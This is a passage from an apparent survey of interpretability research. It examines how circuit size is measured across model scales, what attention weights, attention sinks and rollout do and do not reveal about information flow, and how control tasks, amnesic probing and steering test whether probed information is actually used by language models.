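The first column of numbers corresponds to Venkatesh's measure and the second to Tigges and colleagues' measure. Redundancy raises the first and lowers the second. A score of 1 for Qwen2.5 therefore shows that the behaviour is fragile, but not that one head performs it.

Measured circuit size also depends on how researchers choose heads and score damage. Xu's induction circuits have between 3 and 6 heads in models that use up to 1 billion parameters per token, including three Pythia models with standard attention. Xu selected heads that attended at least 50 times more to the token to be copied than to an average position, and removed them as a group. In Pythia-410M, this reduced accuracy to zero. Pythia-1.4B has the same total number of heads as Pythia-410M, but Venkatesh had to remove 22 of them to do 80% damage.

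Different scoring methods probably explain part of this gap. Xu counted exact predictions, and Pythia-1B got only 4% of these right before any ablation, so a modest drop in ability could bring the score close to zero. Venkatesh measured the model's loss, which can keep rising after the model has stopped giving right answers.

Automated searches also return different circuits for the same behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They varied how common the tokens were and repeated each search three times. The circuits contained different connections, but those found with one kind of token generally helped with other kinds too. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections found under most conditions recovered at least 99% of the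 circuits' performance. Many of the remaining connections therefore add to a circuit's measured size without being evidence of a different mechanism.

### Models above 10 billion parameters

Little work from 2026 measures circuit size in models above 10 billion parameters. The main exception is *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026), which covers 22 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, seven of them above 10 billion. It studies how a model's answer to one question, such as "Is chess a sport?", affects its answer to a second, such as "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Armstrong fixed the first answer as "Yes" or "No" and measured how much this changed the log-odds of "Yes" on the second question.

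To see how many heads carry the effect, Armstrong ranked them by attribution patching and copied the outputs of the top ten from the "Yes" conversation into the "No" conversation. These are the results for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models:

| Model size | Effect carried by ten heads | Ten heads as a share of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 107% | 3.0% |
| 1.5B | 144% | 3.0% |
| 3B | 70% | 1.7% |
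| 7B | 41% | 1.3% |
| 14B | 61% | 0.5% |
| 32B | 58% | 0.4% |
| 72B | 28% | 0.2% |

Values above 100% mean that the other heads push in the opposite direction. In Llama 3.1, the share fell from 79% at 8B to 40% at 70B. Ten random heads carried little or nothing in most models. These results are the best evidence that a behaviour involves more heads in larger models, and they include the model family that Venkatesh found to be concentrated at every size.

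The comparison is limited because ten heads are 3% of the heads in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest. To compare equal shares, we would need to know how much of the effect the top 3% of heads carry in the 72B model. That is about 150 heads, and Armstrong only tested sets of up to 50.

Instruction tuning can also greatly reduce the share of the effect carried by a few heads. In Qwen2.5 7B, ten heads carried 106% of the effect before tuning and 41% after, a drop nearly as large as the one between the smallest and largest tuned models. In Mistral 7B, the share fell from 124% to 52%. The result varied for Qwen3-4B, where the share fell from 134% to 69% in one tuned version but only to 124% in another. All seven models above 10 billion parameters were instruction-tuned, so it is unclear whether their untuned versions would show the same spread.

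The important heads can also change with the prompt. Armstrong normally told the models to answer as a survey respondent. When Armstrong instead told one version of Qwen3-4B to act as a helpful assistant, the ten heads that had carried the effect pushed the answer in the opposite direction.

In every model, from 0.5B to 72B, removing a single direction from the residual stream over a range of layers left at most 17% of the effect. So a behaviour can involve many heads and still depend on one direction that those heads read. This kind of removal also needs to be checked for general damage to the model. In Gemma 2 27B, it multiplied perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 15. When the first token was left unchanged, perplexity rose by only 10%, and the effect of the first answer still disappeared.

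## What attention weights show and what they leave out

A model computes its attention weights in every forward pass, so reading them requires no extra runs, unlike patching. Even in a model with thousands of heads, a researcher can record all the weights at once and draw lines from each word to the words it attends to. But the weights describe only part of what a head does, and they don't show why the head attends where it does.

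### Where a head attends and what it moves

Each attention head has two parts. The query-key (QK) circuit compares positions and produces the attention weights. The value-output (OV) circuit determines what the head takes from each position and writes to the residual stream. If x_s is the residual stream at position s, the head adds this to position t:

$$\text{out}_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, x_s$$

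The contribution from position s is its attention weight multiplied by the vector W_O W_V x_s. Suppose that a head at the final "to" of the Mary and John sentence attends mostly to the first word, "After", whose vector is close to zero:

| Source | Attention weight | Length of W_O W_V x | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "After" | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| "Mary" | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 |

A researcher who relies on the largest attention weight would pick "After", although "Mary" contributes ten times as much. Multiplying each weight by the length of the vector it scales corrects this mistake, but it doesn't show whether the contribution matters, because later layers may not use the direction it points in.

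*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that in Llama 2 7B Chat, the first token attracts heavy attention but has a much smaller value vector, W_V x, than ordinary tokens.

### Attention sinks

Tokens that receive large weights regardless of their meaning are called attention sinks. The usual sink is the first token of the text, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports sometimes receives 20% to 50% of all attention. This may happen because the softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1, so when the head has nothing relevant to move, its attention still has to go somewhere. Attention to a token with a tiny value vector adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

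*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) traces the sink through the layers of Llama 2 7B. Attention to the first token is low until around layer 2, where both it and the length of that token's residual stream vector jump. Sinks also appear in sequences of random tokens, so they don't depend on the text's meaning.

An attention sink can distort averages. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured how average attention falls with distance. In GPT-2 small it fell to 0.0017 at 95 tokens, then rose to 0.0156 at 100 tokens. The rise was a sampling accident, because the target position at that distance was the first token. They left the 100-token point out of their analysis.

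Sinks may still be useful to the model, and they may be why Armstrong's ablation in Gemma 2 27B did much less damage when it left the first token unchanged.

### Following attention through several layers

After the first layer, the vector at "Mary" no longer represents only the word "Mary", because attention has mixed in information from earlier words. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to trace this mixing back to the original tokens. It averages the heads of layer ℓ into one matrix A_ℓ, adds the identity matrix I to represent the part of the residual stream that stays in place, and multiplies the layers together:

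$$\hat{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_\ell + I), \qquad R = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2 \hat{A}_1$$

The entry R_{t,s} estimates how much of the final vector at position t comes from token s. In a two-layer example with tokens A, B and C, B gives 0.8 of its layer 1 attention to A and 0.2 to itself, while C attends only to itself. In layer 2, C gives 0.6 to B and 0.4 to itself. Rollout attributes C's final vector 70% to C, 18% to B and 12% to A, although C never attends to A directly.

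The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that rollout, Abnar and Zuidema's method of following attention across layers, agrees better with gradient and ablation measures than raw attention weights do. But rollout leaves out the value vectors, the output matrices and the MLPs, and it assumes that half of every vector stays at its own token position at each layer.

Attention sinks make these omissions worse. If every position gives half of its attention to the first token in every layer, rollout assigns that token a quarter of the remaining attribution at each layer. After 32 layers, it attributes 99.99% of every final vector to the first token. Yet if that token's value vectors are close to zero, attention moved almost no information from it to other positions.

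### The dispute of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace made the best-known objection to reading attention weights as explanations. They showed that attention distributions very different from the learned ones could produce the same predictions. Also in 2019, Serrano and Smith found that removing tokens with high attention often had little effect, while removing tokens with low attention sometimes caused large failures, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026).

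Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one, a claim that *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) also relies on. Even if other weights would have produced the same output, that doesn't change which weights the model used.

Both sides can be right because a head's output depends on its OV circuit as well as its attention weights. Moving weight between two tokens with nearly identical value vectors leaves the output almost unchanged. The original weights still accurately record where the head attended, but a researcher has to intervene on the model to find out whether attending to one token rather than the other mattered.

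*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compares attention weights with activation patching in a transformer that takes a numbered list of coefficients as input and is trained on a number-theory problem. Coefficients 11 and 13 received the most attention. Activation patching ranked coefficient 31 first, although it received less than 1% of the attention in the head shown, and coefficient 11 was not in the top ten. One could correctly infer from the attention weights that prime-numbered positions mattered, but not which ones.

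### Two tests on recent language models

Most experiments in the 2019 dispute used text classifiers built on encoders, which read a whole text at once. Two studies from 2026 tested decoders, transformers that generate text and attend only to earlier positions.

Dangal and Shakya tested whether changing attention changes behaviour in GPT-2 small, OPT-1.3B, and the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2. In every head, they added a constant to the attention score of each function token (an article, preposition or punctuation mark) before the softmax. With a constant of 2, average attention to function tokens five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in Llama 3.2 1B. The relative increases were 16% and 24%, but the share of all attention that moved was much smaller.

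The change made no significant difference to GPT-2 or Llama 3.2 1B. It helped OPT-1.3B slightly at short distances and hurt it slightly at longer ones. It seemed to hurt Llama 3.2 3B, but that result comes from only two random seeds.

The increase in attention is surprisingly small. Adding 2 to a score multiplies the token's weight by 7.4 before the softmax normalizes it. Within a single head, a rise of only about 20% would require function tokens to already hold around 80% of the attention, which is hard to reconcile with strong attention sinks. The intervention may have been weaker than intended. Dangal and Shakya also checked the intervention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of their null results concern distances of 40 to 90.

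In another experiment by Dangal and Shakya, the models had to pick the right name from four in a text. When the relevant fact was 10 tokens back, Llama 3.2 1B succeeded 35.5% of the time and OPT-1.3B 36%. At 80 tokens, they succeeded 58.5% and 84% of the time, although average attention is much lower at that distance. The facts were also farther apart in that layout, which may have helped. Dangal and Shakya count OPT's larger gain as further evidence against attention as a predictor of accuracy. But OPT's attention falls more slowly with distance, so we would expect it to gain more if attention did predict accuracy.

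Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, asked whether an open model can explain a closed one. They read the attention of five open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters as the models answered yes/no questions about short passages. They also removed one sentence at a time and measured the change in the log-odds of the answer. The table gives the median share of variance explained (r²) across pairs of open models:

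| Measured in one model | Measured in another | Median r² |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention to each sentence | Average attention | 0.904 |
| Rollout | Rollout | 0.861 |
| Effect of removing each sentence | Effect of removal | 0.399 |
| Average attention | Effect of removal | 0.005 |
| Rollout | Effect of removal | 0.003 |

The models attended to much the same sentences, but attention hardly predicted which sentences changed the answer when removed. On the other benchmarks, the median scores for predicting these effects from attention were at most 0.053. Attention rollout was also nearly unrelated to average attention (r² of at most 0.054), so these two summaries of the same weights pick out different sentences.

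The last two rows compare attention in one model with removal effects in another. Attention is very similar across models, which limits the effect of this mismatch. For a pair of models with the median values, a model's own average attention could explain at most about 14% of the variance in its removal effects.

A more serious problem is that attention is never negative, while removing a sentence can push the answer towards either "yes" or "no". Chlenski and colleagues correlated attention with these signed changes, according to their formula. Attention that perfectly tracked the size of every effect could therefore have a correlation near zero if the effects were evenly split between the two answers. Comparing attention with the absolute size of the effects would be a fairer test.

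Both studies also average over all heads. The name mover heads in GPT-2 small copy the name they attend to, but their weights would barely affect an average over 144 heads. The evidence against interpreting a model's overall attention is fairly strong, but it doesn't rule out interpreting the weights of a particular head whose OV circuit and causal effect are known.

### Functions shared between heads

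Even for a single head, the weights can mislead if its work makes sense only in combination with other heads. Suppose that two heads copy the same kind of information, and head 2 writes it with the opposite sign:

| | From "Mary" | From "store" |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1: attention | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Head 2: attention | 0 | 1 |
| Head 1 writes 2 × attention | 1 | 1 |
| Head 2 writes −1 × attention | 0 | −1 |
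| Total | 1 | 0 |

Head 1 appears to attend equally to "Mary" and "store", and head 2 appears to attend only to "store", but together the heads copy only "Mary". Other functions could use the same two heads in different proportions.

In attention superposition, several heads jointly carry out one function, and each head takes part in several functions. This corresponds to superposition in the residual stream, with heads in place of dimensions. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a toy model that researchers at Anthropic built in 2024, in which two heads carry out five functions.

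A head can also have several functions without superposition. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *HeadVis* that a head can write unrelated information in different directions, so later layers can separate its functions without relying on other heads. A single neuron can't do this, because it always writes in the same direction.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for superposition in an 18-layer language model. They trained a 100,000-feature replacement for an attention layer. Each feature moves information using its own weighted mix of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features were harder to interpret. Any restriction would be expected to reduce accuracy somewhat, though, and they present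 these results as preliminary.

A sparse dictionary trained jointly on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries, which suggests that some functions are spread across layers. If so, studying one layer at a time would miss part of them.

### Splitting attention into smaller units

Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), developed by He and colleagues, replaces each attention layer with thousands of small heads. Each small head can write in only one direction, and only a few are active at any token. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replace the 12 original heads in each layer, with 64 active at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 replace the 32 in each layer, with 128 active at a time. Training minimises the difference between the replacement's output and the original layer's.

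The small heads often have narrow functions. When Llama 3.1 8B processes "36+62=", three of them respond to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Another three identify 62 in the same way. The attention weights of an original head wouldn't show these separate functions.

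He et al. counted how many original heads account for 90% of each unit in Pythia-160M. Their appendix reports that about half of the units come mainly from one head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. This conflicts with the main text, which says that only about 25% are spread over several heads.

Each figure could also be interpreted another way. One small head that predicts "you" after familiar phrases draws almost equally on two original heads, both induction heads. The two original heads could be redundant copies of the same function.

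The method also has technical limits. Groups of small heads share queries and keys because performance dropped sharply when He and colleagues gave each head its own smaller QK circuit. Most of the small heads are inactive.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reaches a similar result by splitting each weight matrix into simple pieces, so that only a few are needed to reproduce the model's output on any given input. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the pieces in the attention layers usually spanned several heads.

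Luger and colleagues say they know of no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real large language model. They would want to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in each head separately but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together. Existing results show that descriptions spanning several heads are often more compact, but not yet that any particular function can't be understood one head at a time.

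### What frozen attention leaves out

Anthropic's attribution graphs map how features influence one another on a single prompt. They do the opposite of attention tracing, because they track the information that heads move but treat the attention weights as fixed. This makes the influence of one feature on another linear, but it leaves out any influence that works by changing the weights. If a weight falls from 0.9 to 0.1 while the value stays at 1, the head's output falls by 0.8, but the calculated change is zero when the weight is frozen at 0.9.

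Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph for this prompt contained a strong link from the first "Sally" to the output, which showed that the model copied the name but not how it selected it. The graph for a multiple-choice question has the same limitation. It links the letter "B" to the answer "B" but does not show why the model attended to B and not to A or C.

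The graphs also added together all the heads that could carry a link. When two features are several layers apart, the number of possible paths through the heads grows exponentially with the distance, so identifying the responsible heads takes a lot of computation.

### Query-key attributions

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing information. They use sparse dictionaries at every layer, so each link crosses only one layer and they can calculate each head's share of it. They then explain the head's attention score, before the softmax, as a sum over pairs of features:

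$$x_t^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_s \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \,\big(f_i^{\top} W_{QK} f_j\big)$$

W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices, f_i is the direction of feature i, a_i is the strength of feature i at the querying position t, and b_j is the strength of feature j at the attended position s. The sum is exact when it includes bias and error terms. Each term shows how much one pair of features increases attention from t to s. For example, a term can show how much a feature at "Aunt" increases attention to a position with the feature "name of an aunt or uncle".

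Kamath and colleagues used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku judges whether a banana is yellow. They found that one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they don't. They had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side switched the attention from the first set of heads to the second, and the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

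In the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues had to remove the feature for names of aunts and uncles from the keys of between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to stop the model from repeating "Sally". When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they had to change fewer than half as many. Other heads had evidently been compensating by changing where they attended, so self-repair affects attention patterns as well as outputs.

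An acknowledged limit of the method is that it explains a position's score but not how other positions' scores affect its share of attention. A score of 5 gives a position 99% of the attention if the only alternative scores 0, but 50% if the alternative also scores 5. The method breaks down the first position's score the same way in both cases. A researcher can inspect the other positions' scores by hand, but the method has no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

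*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes a related approach that splits the weights themselves into components. For duplicate token head L3H0 in the indirect object circuit, the components that contributed most to attention between the two mentions of "John" responded mainly to "John". Ablating them greatly reduced that attention.

### Contrastive covariances

Query-key attributions need a trained dictionary. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid this by choosing one property in advance, such as whether a word belongs to the category the prompt asks about. For each query q they collect keys k⁺ that match on that property and keys k⁻ that don't, while keeping other factors the same as far as possible. The difference between the average products isolates the property's effect on attention:

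$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^{\top}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^{\top}\big]$$

A singular value decomposition of ΔC then gives the directions in the queries and keys that represent the property, and the number of dimensions required to represent it.

Lee and colleagues applied this method to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B. In one task, the model reads a list of things in boxes, such as a hat in box O and jam in box Z, and has to find the jam. In Llama, the method separated two ways of finding it. One matches the order of the items and uses two or three dimensions, and the other matches the word "jam" and uses nine or ten. Swapping either set of dimensions between two boxes' keys moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random sets of the same size had almost no effect.

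The method requires the researcher to know which property to look for, and it leaves part of the attention score unexplained. It also failed in toy models when two properties together needed more dimensions than the head had. The head then stored them in overlapping directions, and the method no longer recovered the right number of dimensions for each. How often this happens to heads in real models is unknown.

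### Looking at heads on ordinary text

Each of these cases starts from a chosen task, but a head may do something different on other text. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, which shows what a head attends to across a large dataset and calculates QK attributions for any pair of tokens.

Earlier work had linked one attention head in Claude 3.5 Haiku to measuring the width of lines. Further analysis showed that the head attends from one line break to the previous one, between the parts of a long word, and between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The queries, keys and outputs for these three behaviours formed separate clusters. This description was still incomplete, because the head attends strongly between the tokens of a year only for years from 1000 to 1986, a restriction that neither the attention patterns nor the QK attributions had revealed.

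Following attention from word to word can fail because a word's position may hold information copied from elsewhere, which the word itself doesn't reveal. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, another head attended strongly from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. The later head, which tends to attend from a place to things that don't belong with it, was responding to that copied information. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

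Tests on constructed sentences supported this account. Each of 185 sentences listed five cities as belonging to a country, but one of the cities was foreign. The country's token attended most to the foreign city in 98% of the sentences. The pattern was less clear on ordinary text, and Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what the head does. Like the work on query-key attributions, their analysis examines one pair of tokens at a time, so it would miss a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B".

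### Attention in larger models

The clearest trend with model size is that attention sinks become stronger as models grow. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) compares Llama 3.1 models from 8 to 405 billion parameters on 170 prompts, measuring the share of heads that give the first token attention above 0.8. The 8B model has weaker sinks and a larger share of active heads than the bigger models. A growing share of the attention in larger models may therefore be a poor guide to where information flows.

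Some models also develop secondary sinks, which are other tokens that start attracting attention in the middle layers. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* reports them in six of eleven model families, all from the Qwen series or derived from it. They are weak or absent in small base models. In most of the larger models, they appear and disappear at fewer distinct layers as size increases, which may make them easier to recognise.

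There is no comparable evidence for attention superposition. He et al. trained replacements for models with 160 million and 8 billion parameters, but they counted how many heads each unit spans in the smaller model only. Anthropic's case studies all concern Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size is not public. Chlenski et al. studied models across a 28-fold range of sizes. Even the smallest attended to much the same sentences as the larger ones, but they report no trend in how well attention predicts the effects of removing text.

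## Information a probe can read but the model may not use

A linear probe can mislead in two ways. It may detect information that the model never uses, because a probe can use anything in the activations that helps predict the label. It may also miss information that the model does use, if the model stores it in a form the probe can't read. The first problem is more familiar. For example, the residual stream carries the identity of each word, so a probe may be able to learn any label that depends only on the word, even if the model never uses that label.

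### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe that correctly labels parts of speech may be reading them from the model's representations, or it may have memorised each word's usual tag. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can memorise tags. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 part-of-speech tags, kept that tag wherever the word appeared, and trained an identical probe to predict it. The language model can't have learned these random tags, so the probe has to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

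They tested ELMo, a language model from 2018 that uses recurrent networks instead of a transformer:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

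The probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 20 points higher on the random one. Its extra capacity was mostly used for memorising. Dropout, the usual way to limit a powerful probe, didn't reliably help.

Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

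Other researchers objected to the design of the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but gets only one tag in the control task, so memorisation is the best strategy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the amount of information needed to transmit the labels and the probe together, which penalises complicated probes. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the model scored 74.5% on random tags, although other tests in the paper suggested it was highly selective. The random tags depend only on the word, which the representation contains, so a high control score doesn't have to come from the probe's own capacity.

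A control works best when it targets the shortcut likely to inflate the probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a given hidden state will succeed. States from early in the chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels still outperform the control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5 7B. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) adds baseline probes on an untrained model and on the raw input. If either does as well as the main probe, the main probe's score is not evidence that the model learned the property.

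### Amnesic probing

None of these controls tests whether the model uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing what the probe reads and measuring the model's behaviour. They trained a linear classifier for a property and projected its direction w out of the activations:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

They repeated this with new classifiers until none could beat guessing the most common label, a procedure called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They then passed the result to the rest of the model. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

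The model was BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. Before any removal, it predicted about 94% of words correctly when it could see them in the input. These results are for its last layer:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
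| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe could detect where phrases start, but removing that information did not hurt performance, so the model's last step doesn't seem to depend on it. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. Little can be concluded from the result for grammatical relations, because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and removing that many at random was almost as damaging.

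Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to where a property matters. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although a probe could read that information accurately only towards the last layers. Choosing the layer with the best probe would therefore have missed layer 3. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model, a full probe could distinguish the tasks at every layer, while intervening had its largest effect at layer 5.

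### Damage to related features

Amnesic probing assumes that the removed directions carry only the property in question. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that these directions often carry other information too. They prove that, under certain conditions, a probe gives weight to correlated features even when the property's own features would predict it perfectly.

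Suppose a model stores a person's profession in one dimension and their gender in another, and a classifier chooses between two professions by the sign of the first coordinate. Profession and gender correlate in the data, so the gender probe learns the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Projecting out the learned direction moves a person at (1, 2) to (−0.32, 0.24), which reverses the predicted profession. A person at (1, −2) moves to (1.6, −1.2) and keeps the correct prediction, so the removal has made the classifier's answers depend on gender, which it previously ignored.

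Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in trained models. They built classifiers that ignored a chosen property and then removed that property with INLP. In one test, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the property was the presence of words such as "never". Accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever the property correlated with the right answer in the data used for removal. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier used the property. The random-direction control offers little protection against this error, because random directions rarely align with the correlated feature.

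More precise removal reduces the collateral damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the BERT study with mean projection, which removes one direction per class: the difference between the class's average activation and the average of the rest. The table shows word accuracy, which was 94.1% before removal:

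| Property | INLP | Random control | Mean projection | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

In this rerun, INLP did less damage than random removal for two of the three properties, so it gave no evidence that BERT uses them. Mean projection gave evidence for all three, but removing the 12 parts of speech lowered performance by 7 points, compared with 32 in the original study. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, gave even smaller drops for all three. Neither mean projection nor LEACE fully answers the objection from Kumar and colleagues, because the class averages also differ on features correlated with the property.

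Another option is to swap the property's value instead of deleting it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) evaluates interventions by their completeness (how fully they change the target property) and by how well they preserve other properties. The paper calls this preservation selectivity, but it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name. In BERT's last layer, changing a singular subject to plural scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for preservation. Deleting the subject's number with the same kind of classifiers scored 0.33 and 0.78.

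They suspect that deletion does badly because the subject of every English sentence is singular or plural, so the edited activations match no possible input. This could also make their measurement unfair to deletion, since the probes used to measure completeness were not trained on such activations. The swap was less reliable in layers 1 to 9, where nonlinear edits did better.

### Information the probe misses

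Removal can also leave usable information behind. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words visible, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of normal accuracy. The later layers probably rebuilt the information from a nonlinear form, or from the special tokens the procedure left untouched.

*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) shows how redundant information can produce a false negative. If an activation contains the same grammatical information twice, the model may use one copy while the probe learns the other. An edit guided by the probe then changes only the probe's copy, so the output stays the same and the model appears not to use the information.

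They found this kind of redundancy in BERT. One half of a layer 4 activation carried an estimated 2.2 nats of information about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, and the other half carried 2.6, but together they carried only 2.7. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

To fix this, they hid a random part of the activation at each step of the probe's training, which forces the probe to rely on every copy of the information. In a version of BERT trained to answer questions, edits guided by these probes clearly changed the answers, while those guided by ordinary probes had small or noisy effects. The new probes were less accurate at their own task, so choosing the most accurate probe would have given the wrong result. In two other versions of BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, neither kind of probe revealed any use of grammar.

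A probe can also fail because the model encodes the information nonlinearly, as with the two features that shared one number in the first section. A failed probe therefore rules out only the forms of information it could have detected. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for a language model's representation of a path that the model did not choose. In an early version of the experiment, a probe that could identify the chosen path could also identify the other by elimination. After Sion removed this clue, accuracy was 52.1%, not significantly above the 50% expected by chance. Sion had checked that the method could detect other signals, but did not conclude that the model doesn't represent the path.

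### From training a probe to steering the model

Sakata, Ito and colleagues carried out most of these checks in one study, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026). They asked whether models represent facts such as "Tokyo is part of Japan" and "Japan is part of Eastern Asia". For each kind of relation, they fitted a linear map from the child's representation ("Tokyo") to its parent's ("Japan"). Inverting the map gives each parent a direction v, and they predicted the parent whose direction best matches the child's activation.

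To test steering, they replaced a parent c with another, c′, by changing the child's activation at every layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \beta\,\|h\|\,(v_{c'} - v_c)$$

The constant β sets the strength. An edit succeeds if the model then gives the new parent a higher probability than the old one. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, except that the shuffling test covers all four models in the study:

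| Step | Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Train on some branches, test on others | 75% accuracy | The parent is linearly readable, even in branches absent from training |
| Shuffle the parents at test time | 0.7% to 1.8% accuracy | The score depends on the particular parent, not just on its level in the hierarchy |
| Use one map for all subjects | 66% accuracy, 36% steering success | Some readable cues are common to places, people and organisms, but steering depends more on the subject |
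| Steer with the separate maps | 56% success, against 0.14% for random directions | These particular directions can change the answer |

The shuffling test is weaker than a control task. Sakata and colleagues did not retrain the map on random parents, so the test doesn't measure how well the method could fit arbitrary labels. Testing on new branches partly makes up for this, since memorising the Europe branch doesn't help with the Asia branch.

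The gap between reading and steering was wider when a map was trained on one subject and used on another. The map often read the second subject fairly well, but for some pairs of subjects it almost never steered the model.

The steering score is also lenient, because the new parent only has to rank above the old one. It became the model's top choice in just 31% of cases. A successful edit shows that the direction can control the answer, but it doesn't show that the model relied on that direction before the edit. The edit may also be larger than any natural difference between the model's representations of, say, a French and a German city.

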